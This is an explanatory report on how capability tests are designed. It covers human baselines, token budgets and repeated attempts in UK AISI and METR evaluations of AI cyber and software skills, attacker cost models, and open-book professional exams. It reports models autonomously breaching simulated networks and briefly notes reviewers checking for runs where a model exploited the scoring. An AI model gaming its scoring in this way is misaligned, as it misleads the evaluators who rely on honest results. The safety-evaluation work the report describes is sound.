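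The GPT-4 percentile would have fallen short on several of these points, even though the human comparison group was large and had good reason to try hard. OpenAI did not say who was in that group. The percentile also does not reflect differences in test conditions. People sat a closed-book exam for 12 hours, whereas GPT-4, as Martínez notes, had absorbed so much text in training that it was in effect taking an open-book exam.

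Developers who follow the standard must also justify any human summary figure that is neither an average nor the same measure they use for the model. Suppose ten specialists each have a 20% chance of solving a task. Their average success rate is 20%, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 89%. A model with a 20% chance on each independent attempt is as good as the specialists, and it also has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Comparing the model's ten-attempt figure with the specialists' average would make it look more than four times as good as they are, while comparing its single-attempt rate with their combined figure would make it look far worse.

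Estimates of how long a task takes a skilled person need the same care. If an evaluator averages the times of only those who finish, the average leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time, so the task looks shorter than it would be for a typical recruit. The February bar exam has the opposite problem, because the people missing from the group are mostly strong candidates who have already passed.

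Evaluators can't assume that people will try hard, either. Someone who needs a law licence will usually study for months, yet New York's rules still include a provision for candidates who do not make "a bona fide effort to pass". A specialist paid for an afternoon's work has much less at stake. Good pay, practice with the tools and a bonus for success are a form of elicitation for people. If evaluators don't provide them, a model may beat a human baseline that is well below what the same people could do.

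A weak baseline makes a model look more capable than it is, as the February chart did for GPT-4. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this can cause a false alarm. An unusually strong baseline is more dangerous because it can make a serious capability look unimportant. For example, a model that does worse than the world's best virologists may still know far more than anyone a would-be attacker could recruit.

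## Token budgets and repeated attempts in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

An evaluator with 50 million tokens for one task can use them on a single long attempt or on several shorter ones that each start fresh. In a long attempt, the model can see what failed and correct it, much as a writer revises a draft. The shorter attempts are like retakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, calls the first approach serial and the second parallel in *More compute, more capability*.

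Whether one long attempt works better than several short ones depends on the task. One of AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to attack, and no model AISI tested could finish it on less than 30 million tokens. Five attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed, while one attempt of 50 million could have succeeded. Several fresh attempts work better on a short task that is easy to start badly. If a fifth of attempts start well and succeed, and the rest never recover from a bad start, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 67%, compared with 20% for one long attempt.

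Examiners usually fix the length of an exam and argue about how many retakes to allow. AI evaluators have to choose both the token budget for each attempt and the number of attempts. Until recently they gave little thought to the budget, because most models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help them.

### Raising the limit on each attempt

That changed with the models of late 2025. For AISI's March 2026 paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the AI security company Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the loop between model and scaffold. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, AISI also gave the models a tool that compressed the record of their earlier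 work.

The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and newer models gained more than older ones. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. If the same trend continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%, so measuring the last part of a model's ability takes many more tokens.

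In these tests, AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. It ran enough attempts to show that scores rise with the token budget, but too few to estimate any one success rate precisely.

A graph of a model's score against its budget is a capability curve. If the curve is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has gone flat, more tokens of the same kind are unlikely to help, though a better scaffold still might. Evaluators can get most of the curve from one set of long runs, by noting when each run succeeded and counting it as a failure at every smaller budget. (This assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. A model that knows its budget might pace itself.)

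Extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work. When its code fails, for example, a model can read the error message and try again. AISI's follow-up study found that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks, and that raising it to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on a set of hard academic questions. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions where a model gets no error message after giving poor advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

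The evidence is less settled for software than for cyber tasks. In March, AISI noted results from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, which suggest that the gains at high budgets may not hold for all software engineering tasks. The follow-up did find gains on software, and on one of the two task sets they continued at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report. Both findings can be true, because software tasks differ a good deal in how much feedback they give. A budget that is ample for one set of tasks may therefore be too small for another, so an evaluator has to check whether scores on each set have stopped rising as the budget grows.

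### What a token limit does to a time horizon

METR is best known for its time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time. Task length is measured by the time skilled people need, not the time the model takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% (or 80%, for a stricter measure). Reviewers also look for runs where the model exploited the scoring and check whether it had enough tokens.

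The measure averages the six runs, so it describes a single attempt. More attempts would help less than this average suggests. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, for an average success rate of about 50%. It solved only about two thirds of the tasks at least once in six attempts, compared with the 98% expected if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

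AISI applied the same idea to its narrow cyber tasks, using the 80% standard. When it raised the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, the horizon of the leading models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The horizon rose because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, a task that takes a person ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine the horizon.

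A token budget 20 times as large made the horizon only seven times as long. If tokens had been the only obstacle, the horizon would have become at least 20 times as long, so the models must have failed many of the longer tasks for other reasons.

The limit also changes how fast models appear to improve. AISI had estimated, at 2.5 million tokens per task, that cyber horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. A trend that much steeper would turn a doubling time of 4.7 months into 2.9. (That is only an illustration, since the two estimates cover different periods.)

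METR's own trend may have steepened too. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reporting that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In May 2026 it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

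The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to include people who had tried a task and failed. Horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%, and warned that, as models solved most of its tasks, its results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. None of these checks varied the token budget, and AISI's results suggest that the budget can affect the trend more than errors in timing people.

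### What a success costs

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, because a success rate doesn't show whether an attack would be worth an attacker's money. Cost per success is high at a very low token limit because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again because the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong.

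In this made-up task, tokens cost 20 cents per million. Successful runs stop early, so the average attempt costs a little less than its limit allows.

| Token limit per attempt | Success rate | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1% | $0.40 | $40 |
| 10 million | 10% | $1.90 | $19 |
| 50 million | 30% | $8.40 | $28 |
| 100 million | 34% | $15.00 | $44 |

An attacker who can retry freely does best to stop each attempt at 10 million tokens. At that limit, $84 buys 44 attempts and a 99% chance of at least one success, while at 50 million tokens it buys ten attempts and a 97% chance. An attacker who has only one attempt does best with the highest token limit, where an attempt succeeds 34% of the time, compared with 10% at 10 million tokens.

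AISI suggests that evaluators look for the limit with the lowest cost per success, so that they capture most of a model's ability without overspending. This makes sense if the concern is an attacker who can try many times. If the attacker has only one try, a test at that limit would miss more than two thirds of the danger in this example.

Long attempts are cheap compared with most security work. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Repetition raises the total, and ten runs of each of a hundred tasks would cost about $10,000.

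### Twelve successes out of twelve on Zero Energy

AISI's larger tests use what it calls cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

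AISI then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI expected it to remain unsolved for a good while. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, without human help.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median solve cost $429 and took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

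With results like these, the number of attempts hardly matters. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all twelve attempts less than 5% of the time, so a single attempt would very probably have given the same answer. The number of attempts matters much more for a model like the first Mythos Preview, whose ability to succeed would have been missed by a single attempt 70% of the time.

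A third OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI accepts GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The model's failures are therefore evidence about how it performs under the test conditions, but only weak evidence that it could not hack the network at all.

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, which is right for a test of capability. The models had no internet access, which probably made the task harder. But no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Although they had no login credentials, they in effect started from the position of an attacker who already had a foothold.

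AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for an attacker who starts with the same access, but the results could be too high for one who starts outside the network, because nobody knows how many of the 23 successful runs would have got in from there. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

An attacker might make thousands of attempts, but evaluators can seldom afford that many. At $10 a run, 10,000 runs of one task would cost $100,000. The standard estimator for pass@k works only when the evaluator has made at least k attempts, so evaluators have to extrapolate for larger k.

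Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compare ways to predict pass@k for more attempts than an evaluator has run in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The most common way is to plot pass@k against k on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line to the points and extend it. But the points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The true relationship may also not be a straight line, or may become one only at values of k beyond those tested. In the paper's tests, the extended line often gave success rates above 100%.

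Their alternative assumes that each problem has its own chance p of success on one attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The evaluator finds the α and β that best explain the successes and failures so far, then predicts pass@k by averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the distribution.

For α = 1 and β = 9, the average chance on one attempt is 10%, and the prediction simplifies to

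k / (k + 9).

That gives 53% for ten attempts and 92% for a hundred. If every problem had the same 10% chance, the figures would be 65% and almost exactly 100%. The difference comes from the hard problems, which stay unsolved long after the easy ones are solved.

Because the hard problems matter so much when k is large, Kazdan and colleagues also divide their attempts unevenly. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. An easy problem will be solved within a few dozen attempts whether its chance of success is 25% or 75% per attempt, so there is little point in measuring that chance precisely.

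To check the method, they used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, drawn from programming contests, mathematics and a set of harmful requests that models should refuse. They gave the method data from no more than 10,000 attempts in total, or about 50 to 100 per problem, and used it to predict success over as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. Its predictions were the most accurate across the models and datasets. An older method that also fitted a distribution consistently underestimated success over large numbers of attempts, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

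Kazdan and colleagues worked with short problems, though, and their method may do less well on long cyber tasks. A beta distribution assumes that the model has some chance of solving every problem, so the predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest that problems a model can never solve are common. After 50 failures, an evaluator cannot tell a task that is impossible for the model from one that it solves once in 10,000 attempts, so the forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. The forecast is useful for deciding where to run more attempts, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

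The method also can't predict how a model would do in longer attempts. If a model needs 30 million tokens to solve a task, it will never succeed with 10 million, however many times it retries, so a forecast based on those runs could not show that the task is solvable. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget performance from runs with smaller budgets, but it lists this as an open question.

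### Matching the budget to the attacker

An attempt cap like those in licensing could hide risk in these tests. If a model had a 2% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, it would look harmless 92% of the time under a limit of four attempts, as on the US medical exam. An attacker who could use it for fifty attempts would have a 64% chance of getting in.

So the cap on attempts doesn't carry over as a general rule. It makes more sense to require evaluators to make a minimum number of attempts before reporting that a model can't do something.

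There are attackers who can't retry, however, and for them a high pass@k would exaggerate the danger. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, and each failure has a chance d of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. Every attempt ends in a success (chance p), a lockout (chance d(1 − p)) or another try. If the attacker keeps going until one of the first two happens, the chance that it is a success is

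p / (p + d(1 − p)).

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and there is no detection, the attacker always gets in eventually. If 5% of failures lead to a lockout, the chance of ever getting in falls to 69%. If half of them do, it falls to 18%, slightly less than the chance of succeeding within two attempts with no risk of lockout. Reporting pass@50 for that network would give 99.5% and far overstate the attacker's chance.

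Detection could well constrain current models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion tasks, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. These results suggest that models have improved much faster at getting into networks than at staying unnoticed, though they don't estimate d, because the tasks don't measure how often a failed attempt gives an attacker away. AISI's ranges can't yet show whether detection constrains models either. AISI said its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and Zero Energy added automated controls but no staff to respond.

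A lockout also protects only the network that imposes it. An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can move on to the next. If they have a 10% chance at each of 50 companies, they have a 99.5% chance of getting into at least one. A model that poses a modest threat to any one well-watched company can therefore be a serious threat to companies in general.

The budget should therefore depend on the threat. An evaluator should first decide which attacker the test is about, then estimate how much that attacker could spend on one attempt and how many attempts they could make before money, time or the defenders stopped them. The test should allow at least that much of both. A test that allows less can miss a capability the attacker would have, and one that allows far more can raise a false alarm. When in doubt, it is better to allow too much, because the evaluator can correct a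 false alarm by reading off the result at a smaller budget but cannot recover the result at a larger budget from runs that stopped too soon.

Even AISI may be unable to match the richest attackers' token budgets. It is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more tokens no longer enable a model to complete harder tasks. Above that point, a gap between the evaluator's budget and the attacker's matters much less, but a test run below it gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

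The attacker's budget will also grow as the price of tokens falls, because the same money will buy longer attempts and more of them. A company that sells access to a model can close the accounts of people who misuse it, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody can cut off those who misuse it. In AISI's tests during 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones, and early in 2026 the gap was narrower. A test budget that matched the threat when a model came out may therefore be too small within a year, and the evaluator would have to run the test again.

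## Open-book testing of practising physicians

A larger token budget gives a model more time to work, while a search tool gives it facts it would otherwise have to know. Some of the best evidence on how access to reference material changes a test comes from the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies US specialists in internal medicine (internists). ABIM certification is separate from a medical licence, but hospitals and insurers often ask for it. Certificates issued before 1990 last for life, but internists certified since then must keep passing assessments, a process called maintenance of certification.

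Many physicians resented the process. Kuehn (2017), writing for Medscape, listed complaints that it cost too much, took too long and measured the quality of care poorly. One complaint was that the exam was closed-book. Doctors look things up while treating patients, so an exam that forbids it tests them under conditions unlike those they work in. According to ABIM (2017), the board tried an open-book exam because physicians asked for one.

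### The randomised trial

Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, randomly assigned 825 volunteers to four groups. The volunteers had recently passed the board's certification exam or sat its recertification exam. Two groups worked with closed books, and two could use UpToDate, an online reference on diagnosis and treatment. In each pair, one group had the usual time and the other had 15 extra minutes, which separates the effect of the reference from the effect of extra time.

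Everyone answered the same 120 questions, in two modules of 60. Kuehn gives the usual time as two hours. This must mean two hours per module, because closed-book physicians averaged 79 seconds a question, or 158 minutes for all 120. Open-book physicians averaged 110 seconds. They consulted UpToDate on 45% of the questions, according to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017). If they answered the rest at closed-book speed, each look-up added about 69 seconds on average.

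The main worry was that a reference would let weak physicians catch up with strong ones, so the researchers measured each question's discrimination, or how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. A question discriminates well if 90% of strong candidates and 40% of weak ones answer it correctly, and not at all if 70% of both groups do.

Average discrimination was 0.34 with closed books and 0.39 with open books, so the reference slightly widened the gap. Lipner and colleagues calculated these figures with item response theory, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on how a candidate's ability compares with the question's difficulty. In one common version, that chance is

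1 / (1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b))),

where θ is the candidate's ability in standard deviations from the average, b is the difficulty on the same scale and a is the discrimination. Take a question of average difficulty, with b = 0. If a is 0.34, a physician one standard deviation above average has a 64% chance of answering correctly and one equally far below has a 36% chance. If a is 0.39, the chances are 66% and 34%.

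In this model, the information from a question grows with the square of a, so about 91 open-book questions would measure ability as precisely as 120 closed-book ones of similar difficulty. But at the speeds in the trial, the 91 questions would take 167 minutes and the 120 would take 158. A board that cared only about precision could do just as well by keeping the books closed and asking more questions, so the case for open books has to rest mainly on realism.

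Kuehn reports that stronger physicians gained more from the reference than weaker ones. That makes sense, because a doctor has to know what to search for and recognise which advice fits the patient. Lipner and colleagues also found that a single ability explained most of the pattern of right and wrong answers, with or without UpToDate, and concluded that the exam still measured the same thing. The evidence for that is a little weaker than it sounds, because if doctors who know more medicine also search faster, a single ability would fit the results even if the score had come to depend on both knowledge and search skill.

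ABIM had a stake in the result. Its foundation paid for the trial, three of the four researchers worked for the board, and the board had announced in March 2017, before publication, that it would allow references in some assessments. UpToDate was a possible supplier of those references. Random assignment protects the comparison between groups from much of the bias these interests could introduce, but it doesn't protect the choice of what to measure.

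### Higher scores and less time to spare

A study of a real recertification exam, published in April 2018, found a larger change. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References* covered 546 physicians in one medical subspecialty who took the exam between 2013 and 2016. Adjusted for scores on the original certification exam, the average was 534 for those who could use references and 473 for those who could not. Judging from the published standard errors, an average physician with references would outscore about three quarters of similar colleagues without them.

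Physicians with references were also 13 times as likely to finish a section with less than a minute left. The ratio alone does not show how common this was. For example, if 2% of the closed-book group finished that late, about 27% of the open-book group did.

The two studies' findings on scores are consistent, because a reference can raise everyone's score and still leave stronger physicians ahead of weaker ones. ABIM expected open books to have little effect on its pass rate, which is plausible if most physicians already pass comfortably. In the subspecialty exam, however, a gain of 62 points under an unchanged pass mark would let through some physicians who would fail with closed books. These are false passes if the standard is what a doctor remembers, but not if it is what a doctor can work out with a reference. A board that allows references therefore has to set its pass mark again.

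The trial is better evidence of cause and effect, because the subspecialty study apparently didn't assign physicians at random. Those with references may have differed in ways that an old exam score does not capture, such as having studied more recently. But the physicians in the subspecialty study could lose their certificates, while the trial's volunteers were taking a practice exam. Real candidates are more likely to check a doubtful answer, so the trial probably understates how often people would run short of time.

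Even the volunteers felt some time pressure. They averaged 110 seconds a question, and the limits allowed an average of 120 seconds in one open-book group and 135 in the other. Only 54% of those surveyed said they had enough time to look things up. A subspecialty exam with less time per question would leave more candidates rushing to finish, even if they behaved just as the volunteers did.

The time limit also affects what an open-book exam measures. With plenty of time, a physician can look up every answer, so the score depends more on patience and skill at searching. When time is short, only physicians who already know most of the answers have time to look up the rest. Lipner and colleagues' finding that references did no harm comes from an exam with time limits, and it might not hold if the board removed those limits.

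AI evaluators can run into the same problem when they give a model a search tool but leave its token budget unchanged. Reading web pages uses tokens, so the model may run out on long tasks and appear to gain little from the tool. The four-group design is worth copying. An evaluator can run the same tasks with and without the tool, at a small and a large budget, to see whether the tool or the larger budget made the difference.

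The trial tested only one reference, so it can't show what happens when candidates choose their own. Giving everyone the same material, as the US structural engineering exam now does, at least keeps conditions equal.

### Is discrimination the right goal?

Steven Weinberger, a former head of the American College of Physicians, thought that the trial answered a minor question. In an editorial published with it, Weinberger argued that recertification should find gaps in knowledge that matter to a physician's own practice, help the physician close them, and then check that they have closed. I.M. Matters quotes Weinberger's hope that the process would be more than "a hoop to jump through". (Weinberger had received royalties from UpToDate, Kuehn notes.)

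The objection is right that good discrimination does not make a test valid. A question about a rare disease might separate strong physicians from weak ones well but be irrelevant to the patients either group will see. A question that almost every physician answers correctly may do little to rank them, but the board would still want to know who got it wrong. If the board has to decide who passes, it still needs questions that discriminate, because questions that weak and strong physicians answer equally well don't help it decide.

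ABIM's newer home-based assessment, the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, partly does what Weinberger wanted. Since 2022, physicians have been able to answer 30 questions every quarter for five years instead of sitting the ten-year exam. They must answer at least 500 of the 600 questions. After each answer they see an explanation with references, and at the end of the five years they pass or fail. ABIM says that more than 92,000 physicians take part and that 85% of those due for assessment in 2026 chose it. In a survey, 95% of respondents said that they had learned from the questions, but their impressions don't show whether any gaps in their knowledge had closed.

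The board's researchers have also compared scores on this open-book assessment with patient deaths, in a study of more than 4,000 hospital doctors. According to ABIM (2025), there were 4.1 fewer deaths within seven days per 1,000 admissions among patients of the top-scoring quarter than among those of the bottom quarter. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.5 to 7.7 deaths. Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* objects that the deaths occurred in the two years before the doctors enrolled, that the doctors had chosen this form of assessment, and that specialists and many other factors affect whether a patient dies within a week.

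The timing rules out any claim that the assessment itself saved lives. It matters less for the claim that scores reflect how well a doctor practises, since doctors' knowledge probably changes slowly. The other objections apply to both claims. A later study, ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026), measured something closer to the doctor's control. Among patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter, 28.6% received at least one test or treatment of little value, compared with 31% for the bottom quarter. The difference is small and two tests accounted for much of it, but a better-informed doctor would plausibly order fewer of them.

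Both studies used scores from physicians who enrolled in 2022 or 2023, when few would have had an AI tool that could reliably answer the questions. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the same assessment measures now.

### When the book can answer the question

ABIM's code of conduct lets participants use written resources, printed or electronic, as they would in daily practice. It bans getting help from other people and copying or transmitting the questions, "in whole or in part". ABIM's *To Share or Not to Share* (December 2025) warned physicians against taking screenshots of questions or typing entire questions into AI tools.

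Some physicians had already broken the rules on sharing content. In *Protecting the Validity of Assessment*, the board's president, McDonald (2026), announced that February that the board had temporarily suspended a small number of participants. It had invalidated the assessments of an even smaller number, who must now take a supervised exam instead. McDonald gave no figures and did not say how many cases involved AI. The message also lists posting remembered questions in public forums as an offence.

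In May, McDonald told a board meeting that physicians may use any resource they would consult in practice except another person, but may not copy full questions and answer choices into an AI tool (ABIM, 2026). A physician who asks an AI about the case in their own words therefore seems to be within the rules. The boundary is unclear, though, because someone who types in the patient's age, symptoms and blood results has arguably sent the tool part of the question.

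ABIM says the ban is there to protect its copyright and to reduce the risk that later participants will have seen the questions. The leaked medical licensing questions showed that these are good reasons to keep questions secret. But the ban does much less to ensure that the answer is the physician's own, because a careful paraphrase may get the same answer from the AI without exposing the question's exact wording. The board looks for signs that someone knew the questions in advance, so a physician who gets good answers this way may just look well informed.

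AI tools are now good enough to matter in open-book exams. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested models on the January 2026 Spanish exams for entry to specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best result was 94.8% correct on 839 questions. About 81% of the questions were answered correctly by all 12 combinations of model, settings and prompt. Developers have since released stronger models.

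Suppose a strong internist would answer 80% of the questions correctly without help and a weak one 60%. If both copy every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time, both score about 95% and the questions no longer separate them. If each asks the AI about a random 45% of the questions, the share that physicians looked up in the 2016 trial, they score about 87% and 76%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 11, and it would probably shrink further in practice, because the weak internist has more reason to ask. UpToDate had the opposite effect in the trial, probably because physicians still had to find and apply the information themselves.

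An exam that lets doctors use AI to answer written questions mostly tests the part of the job that AI already does well, and it gives little evidence about the part that still depends on the doctor. An exam question comes with the relevant facts already chosen and written down, but in a clinic the doctor has to get those facts from a patient who may be confused or may leave something out. There is still some case for allowing AI in the exam, since doctors will have it at work too and how well they do with it matters to patients. Evaluators who study how much AI helps novices in biology face a similar choice when they decide whether the comparison group may use the internet.

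The board also can't easily allow references while banning AI, because UpToDate itself became available inside Microsoft's AI assistants in March 2026, according to Sermo's *AI in medical education*. ABIM could return to supervised exams with a fixed reference, but physicians would lose the convenience that most of them now choose. It could also test how well physicians use AI. McDonald said this may become part of assessment as responsible use becomes essential to practice.

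Such a test would need cases in which the AI gives a convincing wrong answer, to see which physicians notice. Examiners could not find enough of these just by choosing questions that people find hard. In García-Hidalgo's study, the correlation between question difficulty for people and for models was only 0.40, while a simulation that treated the models as uniformly stronger candidates predicted 0.63. The models' odds of answering correctly were about a third as high on questions with images, but a newer model may not share that weakness. Examiners would have to run current models on each question to find their mistakes, and repeat this whenever physicians switched to a new model.

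## The structural engineering exam's change from personal books to supplied references

The physicians in the UpToDate trial all searched the same on-screen reference, whereas American engineers used to bring whatever books they owned to their open-book licensing exams. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the exams for state licensing boards, has replaced those books with references it supplies on screen. The structural engineering exam was the last to change, in April 2024. Fewer than one in five first-time takers passed its two sections on designing buildings that month, compared with more than half in April 2026.

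### Crates of books and searchable handbooks

NCEES's *Examinee Guide* (2018) told candidates for paper exams to bring their own references. It banned loose and stapled pages but let people mark their books with sticky tabs. There was no limit on quantity. Kaplan-Leiserson (2018), in *The PE Exam*, describes candidates arriving with rolling suitcases, hand trucks stacked with milk crates and, at one site, a rolling bookcase. A volunteer who had long helped write the exams said that well-prepared people usually brought only "a small armload".

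NCEES stopped letting candidates bring their own books partly because they could copy questions into them and carry them out, and partly because computer test centres had no room for crates of books. Volunteers for each exam compiled a handbook of the formulas that candidates were not expected to memorise. The professional exam for chemical engineers was the first to change. Its handbook took 18 months to compile and ran to 597 pages, and the volunteers found errors in the existing references.

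Candidates now see the handbook as a searchable PDF beside the question, according to NCEES's *Examinee Guide* (2026). Some exams also supply design standards, the published codes that a design must meet. All candidates therefore use the same material, without pages they tabbed themselves. They can practise with the handbook beforehand, but not with the exam's version of the design standards, because the publishers license those files for use only during the exam.

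### A limit on how often, not how many times

NCEES allows one attempt at an exam per quarter and no more than three in any 12 months. Candidates pay the full fee each time, $400 for most professional exams. The guide sets no lifetime limit, but state boards can be stricter. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Section 1380.260 Examination* puts a version of the NCEES limit into state law, while the Code of Maryland Regulations' *Section 09.23.01.04* sets a condition for any further attempt after three failures.

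A limit like this slows the effect of luck but doesn't stop it. Under the NCEES limit, the borderline doctor from the earlier example, who has a 16% chance of passing each sitting, would have a 41% chance of passing within a year and could keep trying the next year.

NCEES does more to help repeaters learn and to keep them from relying on memory of earlier questions. People who fail get a report on how they did in each topic, so they know what to study. For its larger exams, NCEES draws a different set of questions for each candidate from a bank, so a repeater is less likely to see the same ones. On the smaller exams, including parts of the structural exam, everyone gets the same questions on the same day.

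### What changed in April 2024

Twelve US states and territories require a structural engineering licence to design some or all structures, typically including hospitals and tall buildings. The exam for that licence has a vertical part, on loads such as a building's own weight, and a lateral part, on forces such as wind and earthquakes. *The New Computer-Based Structural Engineering Licensure Exam* (Stasulis, 2024) compares the paper and computer versions. In each eight-hour part of the paper version, candidates answered 40 multiple-choice questions, then worked through four written design problems on buildings or three on bridges.

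The computer version splits each part into a breadth section of multiple-choice questions and a depth section on either buildings or bridges. Candidates must pass all four sections, but they can take them on different days and retake only those they fail. In the depth sections, computer-marked questions replaced the written problems. A candidate might type in a number, click on part of a drawing or select every correct option, with no partial credit.

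In the year to September 2023, 39% of first-time takers of the paper exam passed the vertical part for buildings and 31% passed the lateral part (NCEES, *Squared*, 2024). At the last paper sitting, in October 2023, 26% passed the vertical part and 39% passed the lateral part (NCEES, *Squared*, 2025). From April 2024 to June 2025, after the exam had moved to computer, 13% of first-time takers (85 of 634) passed the vertical depth section for buildings and 18% (79 of 447) passed the lateral one (NCEES, *Engineering Forum*, 2025).

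Pass rates fell further than these figures show, because the paper rates are for a whole part and the computer rates are for the depth section alone. About 46% of first-time takers passed the vertical breadth section. If results in the two sections were unrelated, about 6% would have passed both at the first attempt. The most that could have passed both is 13%, and only if everyone who passed the depth section also passed the breadth section.

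Some of the "first-time" takers had probably taken the exam before. NCEES's web page on the exam, *Structural*, listed no repeat takers for April 2024, so NCEES apparently counted people who had failed the paper exam as new. Their inclusion is unlikely to explain much of the fall, because at the last paper sitting repeaters had done about as well as first-timers on vertical forces and better on lateral forces.

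Pass rates also changed when the format stayed the same. The vertical pass rate for buildings fell by 13 points between the year to September 2023 and the October sitting, too large a drop to be chance with hundreds of candidates. In Texas, the lateral pass rate rose from 33% to 58% between the two paper sittings of 2023, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Texas PE Examinations Results Summary* (2024). But fewer than 40 people took the exam at each sitting, so luck could account for much of that rise.

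### Too long and too short

Before the change, STRUCTURE magazine's *Big Changes in SE Exam are a Big Concern* (2022) objected that the exam would grow from 16 hours to 21, spread over as many as four days, and might discourage young engineers. After the change, candidates complained that they had too little time.

Both complaints could be right. A depth section had 60 questions in five hours, but 20 of them were unscored questions that NCEES was trying out for future exams, and candidates couldn't tell which ones. Someone who spent the same time on every question would have spent 3 hours 20 minutes on the 40 that counted, compared with about four hours for the written problems on the paper exam.

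Slow software would have made this worse. *What in the World Is Going On With the New Computer-Based Structural Exam* (Josephson, 2024) lists complaints that the references were clunky and slow, that some had no bookmarks, and that only one window could be open at a time. An engineer who needs a load from one standard and a strength formula from another would have to keep switching between them, whereas two paper books could lie open side by side.

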